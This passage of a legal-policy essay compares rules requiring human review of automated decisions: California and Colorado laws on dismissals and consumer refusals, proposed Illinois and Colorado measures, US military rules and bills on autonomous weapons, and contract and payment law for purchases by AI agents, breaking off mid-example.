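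Under SB 947, the human who corroborates the decision may use personnel files, evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The bill also allows "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" (ADS means automated decision system), and because the two options are joined by "or", the reviewer can rely on that data alone. For example, the software might recommend dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 47 minutes. Someone in the personnel office could find the same gap in the scanner log and record the output as corroborated. If the packer had spent that time helping a colleague who fell off a ladder, the log would not show it, and nothing in SB 947 requires the reviewer to ask her.

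Corroborating therefore requires less than deciding. The personnel officer has checked that the software was right about the gap, but a person deciding the case would also have to consider whether 47 idle minutes justify dismissing someone after nine good years. The text is inconsistent on this point, because it first requires the human to "corroborate the decision", which could mean finding the dismissal justified, but later provisions refer only to corroborating the output.

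If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. A personnel officer who hears about the ladder could stop the employer from relying on the idle time, at least on paper, though the employer could still dismiss the packer on other grounds. SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have any training, independence or minimum review time, so the reviewer could be the supervisor who wants to dismiss the packer.

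The duty to corroborate has no express deadline, but the notice requirement implies one. When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must also state in writing that it primarily relied on the software and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. For that statement to be true, the human must have finished both steps before the employer gives notice.

### Five hundred dollars

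Under SB 947, California's Labor Commissioner may investigate violations, issue citations and order temporary relief that keeps things as they were during an investigation. Public prosecutors may also bring cases. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that dismissed 200 people without corroboration would face $100,000 if each dismissal counts once. A court may add punitive damages and legal fees. But SB 947 does not void an uncorroborated dismissal or expressly let the employee sue over it.

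SB 947's burden of proof is more favourable to employees than the one facing debtors in the US, who have to find evidence against the lawyer's account. Once someone has shown that the employer used the software for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This gives employers a good reason to keep review records, although SB 947 does not specify what to record or how long to keep it.

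Many employees may still fail at the first step. The packer gets a notice only if her employer accepts that it primarily relied on the score. If the employer thinks otherwise, she may never learn that there was a score. The burden shifts when an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", which omits termination, apparently through a drafting slip. An employer might argue that the burden therefore does not shift for dismissals. A court would probably reject this, because the same sentence also requires compliance for "the disciplinary or termination decision".

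### What the bill lost

SB 947 was Senator Jerry McNerney's second attempt. The California Legislature passed his first, *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems at work. Newsom objected that this requirement was unfocused and covered even innocuous tools. SB 947 requires notice only after an employer has relied primarily on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. Fisher Phillips (2026), a law firm that represents employers, saw the limits on automated discipline and dismissal as the core of SB 7 that SB 947 kept.

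The legislature then weakened the new bill as well. An earlier version, in an analysis published by the California Legislature, required the human reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. Under that wording, the personnel officer would have had to look beyond the scanner log, and probably talk to the packer. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show other losses:

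- Workers could at first sue for damages themselves.
- They could ask for a copy of the last 12 months of their own data, which became a "description" of it.
- The bill covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, and now covers "employees" and termination.

The last change probably excludes many drivers who work through apps as independent contractors. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide these drivers' cases.

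The unions nevertheless got a law. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) names the California Federation of Labor Unions as the bill's source. Fisher Phillips describes it as half of a union campaign against job losses from AI. The other half is for longer notice of mass layoffs caused by automation. Employers objected to the added burden. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) warned that the new duties would add to existing regulations, and California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026) records that hospitals opposed the bill through a coalition. The final version requires little new beyond a letter from an employer that already has a manager look into each dismissal.

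### A refusal in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the biggest structural change was to replace duties of care and risk assessments with notices about automated decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

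Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. If software "materially influences" a decision with an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a termination, the company must explain the decision within 30 days of making it. The affected person may then request "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

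Suppose a letting company in Denver refuses an application for a flat on 1 March. Its explanation arrives on 31 March, and the applicant asks for a review on 5 April. Draft rules that Colorado published in August gave companies 45 days to answer, so the reply could come on 20 May, when somebody else is probably already living in the flat.

The statute gives no reason for placing human review after the decision. Legislators kept the design of the 2024 law, which had already made human review part of an appeal, most likely because of cost. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between supporters of regulation and people worried about its cost. Technology companies had warned that the old law would drive business out of the state. Review on request is cheaper than reviewing every refusal. If a company refuses 10,000 people and 300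 ask for a review, it needs staff for 300 cases. But the saving comes from not reviewing the other 9,700 refusals, some of which were also wrong.

Colorado's law is narrower than its list of subjects suggests. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that, according to the Colorado Department of Law, the law does not apply to state and local governments and generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. A federal court order temporarily restricts enforcement during a lawsuit involving the AI company xAI.

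### What "material" means

State texts use "material" in two ways. Sometimes it describes the effect on a person. SB 947 covers software that "materially impacts natural persons", and the Illinois bill covers uses with a "material impact" on someone's rights, safety or welfare. Neither text defines the word. In Colorado's main test, "material" describes how much the software contributed to the decision. An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. If the output did not materially influence the decision, a refused applicant has no right to a review under this law, however serious the refusal.

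The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets out two proposed standards for applying this test, and the attorney general's office asked the public to choose between them. Under both, the state would presume material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker either saw the output or saw information it had filtered, and the decision agreed with the output. The company could then rebut the presumption.

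Standard 1 would be hard to avoid, because a factor is trivial only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A factor is not trivial just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial if it was not "substantial", as may happen when other information played a significantly larger role.

Suppose the letting manager in Denver sees a score of 41, then reads the applicant's payslips and two references, and refuses the application. Under Standard 1 the law probably applies, because the score likely had more than a trivial effect on her decision. The company would have a good argument that the law doesn't apply if she had recorded her own judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2 it could instead show that the payslips and references were substantial, that they supported a refusal, and that the manager had the knowledge and authority to decide for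 herself.

The first standard requires better evidence, because a judgment recorded before the score appeared cannot have been influenced by it. A manager who has already seen a score of 41 may read a lukewarm reference more harshly without noticing, and her file will look the same as the file of a manager who ignored the score. Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, also expected companies to fall outside the law more easily under the second standard.

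Either way, a company can avoid the later duties by having a person really decide first, although Colorado never requires this. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive. The letting company could show its managers the payslips first and the score only after they have recorded an answer. If it did this consistently, it might owe most refused applicants no review, but a person would have decided their applications before they were refused, which is better than a review afterwards.

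Industry groups wanted a narrower test. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, noted that California's privacy regulations apply only if the technology is used to "replace or substantially replace" human decisions. It asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a human keeps full authority to decide. But a manager may never use that authority, so having it is little evidence of how much the score influences decisions, as the Austrian court recognised in the case of the job-seeker program. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two consumer groups jointly asked for stronger rules.

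The department's October draft moved some way towards industry's position. It used a standard closer to California's, which sounds more like the second standard than the first, and kept a rebuttable presumption, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) still asked, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months to comply. The department adopted its rules on 19 November (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A day later, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called the two states' thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC*.

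### What a Colorado reviewer has to do

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is the most demanding in the two enacted laws. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision, be trained for the task, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the output and may not "default to" it, a condition that comes close to a ban on rubber-stamping.

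The August draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), added detail:

- Where feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate.
- Senior managers may not steer the result.
- Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.
- The company must give reasons specific to the evidence.
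- It must keep a record of the reviewer's identity and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification.

The department changed the standards for reviewers in October, so some of this may have changed. The proposed record would be useful because its times would allow the kind of check that exposed the four-second review in *Bock*. It would also show what evidence was available to the reviewer, but not whether the reviewer opened it.

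Two examples in the draft require different amounts of review. In one, software predicts that a tenant will not pay, and the landlord does not renew her lease. The software counted breaches of the rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. The reviewer must consider that evidence. In the other, a shopper applies for a store card at the till, and software rejects the application because his credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer need only check that the software worked properly.

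The store card example is hard to reconcile with a statute that directs reviewers to consider primary evidence. It is defensible if the only question is whether a number is below a threshold, since the reviewer then has nothing to judge, and the shopper has a separate right to correct wrong data. But a company might apply the same reasoning to a complicated model and report that the software "functioned as expected" when the reviewer should be judging whether its prediction about the person was sound.

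The draft also said that a company must suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". This would mainly help people who stand to lose something they already have. For the tenant, it could turn a later review into a prior one: if she stays in her home until the reviewer decides, she keeps her lease if the reviewer refuses to confirm the software's result. Suspending the refusal does not help the applicant who never got the flat unless the company keeps the flat empty.

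The main way for a company to avoid a review is to argue that it would not be "commercially reasonable." The adopted rules take account of the possible harm, the cost, technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. The August draft also presumed that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need such as housing. A small landlord could still argue that no one on its staff is independent of the owner who made the decision.

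### Two verifiers for every adverse action

Some Colorado citizens proposed much stricter rules in Initiative #272, the *Secure Digital Infrastructure and Enforcement Act* (2026), which has been filed but is not law. Most of it covers other subjects, including a state store of encrypted personal data and complaint kiosks in jails, but one section sets out a full procedure for prior human decisions.

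1. Software produces an alert about a possible violation.
2. Two randomly chosen people verify it independently. Each must examine underlying records such as video or access logs, because a score or a box drawn around a face is not enough.
3. Each writes down the basis for approving or rejecting the alert.
4. The organisation creates a "Verified Incident Record" with the reviewers' identities, timestamps, the records they examined, the outcome and the reasons.
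5. Only then may it take an adverse action.

This improves on the EU's double check for face recognition, which two people might satisfy by looking at the same match score. It also handles emergencies sensibly. One qualified person may authorise temporary action against an imminent threat of bodily harm, but a second must confirm it within 24 hours. If not, the organisation must undo the action as far as practicable.

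The difficulty is the definition of "adverse action", which covers anything that materially affects a person's liberty, job, housing, credit, benefits, medical care, or access to goods, services or an account. Suppose a bank's software detects someone in another country emptying a customer's account at three in the morning. Blocking the account would affect the customer's access to it, so two people would apparently have to examine the records first. The emergency exception would not apply, because nobody is about to be hurt. The delay for review, which can protect a worker from wrongful dismissal, could cost this customer her savings.

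A shorter draft under the same campaign name, the *AMPLIFY Act*, provides that a review is not meaningful if the reviewer lacks authority or relevant information, or "merely rubber-stamps an automated output". It does not define rubber-stamping. It also forbids organisations to describe a process as meaningfully reviewed by a human unless it meets the standard. Like the US rule on lawyers' letters, the draft creates no new right to a review, and it requires a path to review only where another law or rule already requires review. The draft is unfinished and still contains instructions to the drafter.

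Colorado's legislative staff comment on initiatives before supporters can collect signatures. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's memo on a closely related initiative, *Proposed Initiative Measure 2025-2026 #267* (2026), listed two-step human verification among the measure's main purposes. The staff asked what the measure's single subject was, because the state constitution requires one. They also asked who would create and fund the new Office of Digital Oversight, and whether judges could appoint members of a panel that authorises access to data. These were serious problems with the measure, but the staff asked nothing about how the verification would work, and they should have asked what two reviewers for every blocked account would cost.

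### Continuous review in Illinois

Representative Amy Briel introduced Illinois HB 3567, the *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), in February 2025. The bill would bar state agencies from using an automated system without "continuous meaningful human review" for any function that relates to public assistance, affects legal rights or has a material impact on someone's welfare.

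The bill does not define "continuous". It defines meaningful human review as review, oversight and control of the "automated decision-making process" by trained people who can alter "the decision under review". An agency could argue that a supervisor who watches a dashboard all day and can reverse any case is reviewing the process continuously. A claimant could reply that a decision is not under review if no one has opened it. The claimant has the better reading because the definition includes control as well as oversight, but the drafters could have resolved the question by adding "before it takes effect".

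The bill would require records about the system as a whole, but not about individual reviews. At least one person responsible for human review would have to sign an impact assessment, which the agency would repeat every two years and normally publish. If an assessment showed discriminatory or biased outcomes, the agency would have to stop using the system. The bill gives a claimant no remedy if a review never happened.

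HB 3567 also bars agencies from using such systems to displace state employees or take over their existing duties. This might protect claimants indirectly by keeping caseworkers available to review cases, though it would not ensure that the caseworkers have time to read them.

The bill has not passed. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, which usually means that a bill has stalled (Illinois General Assembly, *HB3567*). A narrower proposal, HB 4980, covers government agencies' decisions about employment and passed a committee that same month, according to the Illinois House Democrats (2026).

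### The four texts side by side

| | California SB 947 (law) | Colorado SB 26-189 (law) | Colorado Initiative #272 (proposal) | Illinois HB 3567 (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Employer "primarily relies" on software to discipline or dismiss | Software "materially influences" an adverse outcome and the person asks for review | Adverse action based wholly or partly on an automated alert | State agency uses software for benefits, rights or functions with a "material impact" |
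| Reviewer | Any human the employer directs | Trained person with authority to override | Two independent, randomly chosen people | Trained people with authority to alter the decision |
| Timing | By the time the employer tells the employee | After the decision | Before the action, with a 24-hour rule for emergencies | "Continuous", undefined |
| Record | Notice to the employee, no retention period | Compliance records for three years | Reviewers, times, evidence and reasons | Impact assessment of the system |
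| Remedy | $500 per violation, through the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to cure | Notice and a chance to contest; reversal of unconfirmed emergency action | Agency stops using a biased system |

A benefits agency that suspends payments automatically would owe no duty to claimants under either of the two laws. SB 947 protects only employees, and Colorado's Department of Law reads SB 26-189 as not applying to governments. Of the four, only the Illinois bill was written mainly for such an agency. But its definition of a public assistance benefit excludes federal programmes, even those the state administers, so a claimant who lost federal food aid would have to rely on the bill's words "material impact".

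## Weapons and the human decision to use force

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 text does not define "appropriate", so the phrase is almost as vague as "continuous" review in the Illinois bill. The directive also does not require a person to decide on each strike.

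The directive classifies weapons by whether a person selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which can be individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets itself once someone activates it. It counts as autonomous even if an operator watches it and can stop it.

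Under the directive, an armed drone is semi-autonomous if an operator has picked out a column of six tanks on the north road and the drone selects which of the six to hit. If a commander instead sets it to attack any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square between two and four in the morning, nobody has decided to attack the particular tank it hits. The drone is then autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group.

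The directive allows both missions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the conditions on the ground and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then act on its own. It adds that requiring human judgment does not mean there is a human in the loop. The commander has given a standing authorisation, much as a shopper might let an AI agent buy anything below a set price.

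This standing authorisation is narrower than a benefits manager's rule that suspends anyone who has been abroad for twelve weeks. The drone must finish its attacks within a period and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or get further input from an operator. But nobody will check again before the drone attacks at 3.12, so the commander has to foresee everything that matters when giving the authorisation at two o'clock, including whether a friendly unit is driving captured tanks of the same model.

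The directive does require people to approve types of weapon in advance. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before the military fields it. They must review it again if changes to its algorithms, targets or environment take it outside the earlier approval. Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

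### Why the military wants "appropriate" to stay flexible

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 paper in which the US government called "appropriate" a "flexible term", reasoning that the right level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon.

Missile defence is the easiest case for letting a system fire without a person approving each shot. If forty rockets are heading for a base, an operator cannot consider each interception separately, and the targets are rockets, not people. The United States has used systems that can fire this way, such as Phalanx and Patriot, for decades.

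Jamming is a harder case because a drone that needs permission for each target is useless once the enemy cuts its link to the operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, accepts that this is the strongest operational argument for autonomy. But it points out that mistakes are also most dangerous in these conditions because nobody can recall the weapon.

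The US government also argues that automated targeting can strike more accurately and put fewer civilians at risk. That may be true of some weapons in conditions the military has tested. But the commander in the example may still need to make a further decision at 3.12, because a drone can select the wrong tank and still hit it accurately.

The argument from missile defence justifies much less than the directive permits. It supports firing automatically at incoming rockets, but not letting a drone hunt tanks near a village with the same freedom. A rule could exempt missile defence but require a human decision on each of the drone's targets, at least while its communications link works.

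### The revision due in September

President Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December.

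A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what the Pentagon would do about those risks if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and must also notify Congress of waivers. These duties do not guarantee that the public will see a new text promptly.

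The Pentagon has changed its targeting doctrine but has not published the change. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a version approved in April describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". It envisages future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones.

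A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true if the official was describing current practice, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to keep it. The assurance of a human in the loop also covers only "critical" decisions.

Anthropic, which supplied AI models to the Pentagon, tried to limit their use by contract and rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, and its ruling still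 stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier evidently takes a large risk if it tries to add a contractual restriction that the directive leaves out.

The directive also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software that recommends targets to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would help with a problem that also arose with Florida's traffic cameras, where the contractor decided which cases the officer saw. If software gives a commander 200 targets to approve in an afternoon, the commander may decide on each one and still depend almost entirely on the software's selection.

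### A stricter principle for nuclear weapons

Congress has been more specific about nuclear weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2025 refers to "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. On that principle, a person must act before a launch, and a supervisor's ability to stop it is not enough. But the provision is a statement of policy, so it does not by itself make an automated launch unlawful.

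*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee did not adopt a further ban on using AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons, which was in a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June.

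A human decision to launch offers limited protection if the reasons for it come from software. Suppose a warning system shows forty incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if no analyst checked the warning.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, would address this by forbidding the military to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, including those to start or stop using nuclear weapons. An analyst would apparently have to check the forty missiles. However, another section exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a warning system is arguably not a weapon. The drafters probably did not intend to exempt warning systems, since that would remove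 much of what the word "informing" adds to the ban.

### Schiff's bill and the committee's draft

Schiff's HALO Act, introduced on 8 June 2026, was one of several bills Democrats introduced that month to put rules on autonomous weapons into law. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly have separate proposals. The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly followed a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which keeps the directive's central phrase.

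| | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee draft | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commanders and operators | Commanders and operators | A "designated commander" |
| On what | Deployment of an autonomous weapon; targets of a semi-autonomous one | The use of force, at "appropriate levels" of judgment | "Each engagement or class of engagements" |
| Information | Feedback on the system's status | Adequate monitoring data | System status and the quality of its data; operators must analyse its output |
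| Record | Auditable technology, but no set record for each strike | Target selection data and logic | Target selection data, decision logic and what the operators did |

The HALO Act uses the strongest language, requiring the designated commander to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". But the words "or class of engagements" apparently still allow the commander to authorise attacks on any tank of one model for two hours. The bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a general responsible for thousands of drones. This definition makes clear whom to hold accountable, but a general is less likely than a captain nearby to know about the captured tanks.

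The bill handles changes to the mission better. A weapon may not expand its targets, area or time limits without explicit human authorisation. Before it attacks a target that nobody has authorised, the designated commander must carry out an "independent review and analysis". If the drone finds a different model of tank at 3.30, it needs human authorisation before attacking it, just as a recalculated benefits order has to go back to the clerk.

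What the drone may do after losing its link is less clear. It is then barred from selecting and attacking "individual targets" or "specific types of targets" that an authorised operator has not already selected. The operator in the example had selected the model of tank but not the individual tank. The drone may still attack if selecting the model is enough, but not if the operator had to select the tank itself. The military most wants autonomy when the link is lost, so the drafters should have specified which reading applies.

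Several exceptions narrow the bill further:

- Its main requirements do not cover a system whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. A program that draws up a list for human approval would probably qualify, so the bill would not require anyone to record how the program chose the 200 targets.
- They also do not apply when there is too little time for "individual human authorization of each engagement", if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. This wording assumes that individual authorisation is normal, although nothing else in the bill requires it.
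- The second exception lists defences against rockets and missiles, and then "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but the text exempts the drones themselves.

Neither the directive nor the HALO Act lists the facts a person must check before a strike, such as whether civilians are nearby or how old the images are. The HALO Act requires operators to analyse the output under the law of armed conflict, which covers these matters in general terms. Under the Act, tests "may" also examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Such tests would be among the best evidence that the human decision is real, and they should be compulsory.

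The HALO Act's record is much more useful than a supervisor's signature on a tax penalty, because an investigator could compare what the system recommended with what the operator did. The remedy is also strong on paper, since the Defense Secretary would have to review every covered system already in use and immediately stop using any he could not certify. But the same paragraph also calls for his justification, if any, for "continued use", which seems to contradict the order to stop.

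The committee's draft would require weapons to let an operator intervene, stop an attack or take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by changing policy. But it leaves the level of judgment for a particular strike as open as before, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

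The House version is less demanding and would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind. The House Armed Services Committee approved that version on 5 June, and the Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. As of July, Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass the full Congress.

### Five seconds

A different approach is to guarantee the operator time to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack.

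The group draws on two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado, and the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Army then put its launchers on standby so that they would not fire without a deliberate human step. In the second, an officer ordered the launchers back to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the order automatically started an attack. The officer either did not know this would happen or had forgotten.

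The second accident shows why it matters what a person has decided. A human command came before the missile launch, and a log would have shown the two in the right order, but the officer had decided only to get the launchers ready. A five-second delay might have helped if the screen had made clear that a missile was about to launch, but it would have done nothing if the officer had still believed that the launchers were merely warming up.

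The group bases its five-second figure on research into how quickly people understand a situation, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on identifying friendly forces. It interprets this research as showing that people cannot gain even a minimal understanding in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. Five seconds is a compromise between those figures, and the group calls it a floor, not an ideal.

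These figures only weakly support a precise legal limit. Recognising that a lorry is braking is easier than telling whether a distant lorry carries ammunition or refugees. The group itself argues that with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot accidents, the difference between automatic and manual control becomes meaningless. Those ten seconds ran from detection to impact and so included more than the decision, but the comparison does not suggest that five seconds is generous. A US court found four seconds too short for a lawyer to check a debt lawsuit over about $8,000.

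The time an operator needs also depends on what they already know. An operator who has followed one vehicle for an hour may need only a moment to judge a recommendation to attack it, while one who has just looked up needs much longer. At five seconds per target, one person could approve 720 targets in an hour. If thirty targets appear on the screen together and the law counts them as one attack, the operator has five seconds for all thirty, or a sixth of a second each.

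A delay also does not require anyone to approve firing. If the weapon fires after five seconds unless the operator objects, the operator can only stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation says its rule would make human approval the default, but Congress would have to write that requirement separately.

The main objection is that a five-second delay could lose a battle, because the side that can observe, decide and act faster has an advantage, and an enemy without the rule could shoot first. In reply, the group would exempt defensive systems that cannot wait and let commanders waive the rule for a mission if they notify Congress. It also quotes Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who argues that keeping a human in the loop often adds little delay because the person need only authorise the target, not steer the weapon.

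Scharre's point is convincing for a drone that takes ten minutes to reach its target, because the operator can decide during the flight. It does not work for a jammed drone, which cannot contact its operator. Commanders would need a waiver for such missions, and if they expect jamming in most of a war, the waiver could become routine. The notice to Congress would at least show how often commanders used the waiver.

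### Rules to be drafted in Geneva

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that human operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI then selected the specific target, apparently the propane tanks.

Governments have discussed such weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on the basic elements of a definition. At a conference in Geneva on 21 November, they agreed to start developing rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a nonbinding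 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The negotiators' working text refers to both human judgment and human control. The difference matters because American policy requires judgment but not manual control of the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. Forty-two states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication. NATO's principles include the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". British policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". It explains the latter as "context-appropriate human involvement", which is nearly as flexible as the American requirement for judgment.

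The forum works by consensus, so any government can block a text it dislikes. The forum is therefore more likely to adopt a phrase that every side can interpret in its own way than a requirement to decide on each target. The experts could still give "control" a definite meaning by requiring limits on the area, duration and types of target, and a new human decision whenever the weapon would exceed them. The commander's drone could probably meet those terms without anyone deciding on the tank at 3.12. The drone in Zaporizhzhia might meet them too, if its operators had authorised an attack on anything at the petrol station.

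## Purchases and payments made by AI agents

Commercial law mostly does not require a person to decide on each purchase. If a company's software orders tyres from a supplier's software, US law will normally treat the result as a contract, even if no person at either company was involved in the order. The same rules apply to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as comparing products, filling a basket and paying. Payment law is stricter in places, especially in the EU, where a customer's approval usually covers one amount and one recipient.

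### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main US text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

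The drafters reasoned that a program is a tool and that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does. In one of their examples, a company programs its computer to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. The computer's order counts as the company's own act, as if an employee had typed it.

This reasoning applies less easily to an AI agent. The company's order follows from its choice of stock level, whereas a person who tells an agent to "find some decent running shoes" has not chosen the shop, the shoes or the price. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Courts will probably still hold the user to the contract, because the shop cannot see what instructions the agent received.

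The Act only prevents a contract from being challenged because it is electronic or because nobody reviewed it. The drafters stressed that it doesn't change the rest of contract law. For instance, it would not let a California insurer use an automated system in place of the doctor who must decide on a denial.

### When the agent orders a thousand

The Act's rule for mistakes, in Section 10, protects people who deal with someone else's software. For example, a buyer who types 1,000 into a shop's website when she wants 100 can cancel the order if the website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

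A seller can avoid this risk by showing a confirmation screen. The rule thus gives sellers a reason to let a person check an order before it becomes final, but the Act does not require anyone to do so.

If the buyer's own agent changes an order for 100 into one for 1,000, the special rule does not help her. The drafters treated a program's mistake as a system error, governed by any security procedure the parties had agreed on or, if there was none, by the general law of mistake. Her best argument under that law is that the shop had reason to know of the mistake. That argument should succeed for a household that orders 1,000 kettles, but probably not for one that orders two instead of one. A confirmation screen also offers little protection if the agent that misread the order is the one that clicks "confirm".

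### Eighty euros to shop A

EU law ties approval much more closely to the particular payment. When a customer starts an online payment, the bank must usually apply strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Article 5 of the EU's technical standards, *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, also requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and to generate a code specific to both. According to the recitals, the code can be a one-time password or a digital signature (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

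Suppose Marta asks an agent to buy running shoes.

1. The agent finds a pair at shop A for €80.
2. Marta's bank shows "€80 to shop A" on her phone.
3. She approves with her fingerprint, and the bank's system generates a code for that amount and that shop.
4. Shop A adds €15 for delivery, and the agent tries to pay €95.

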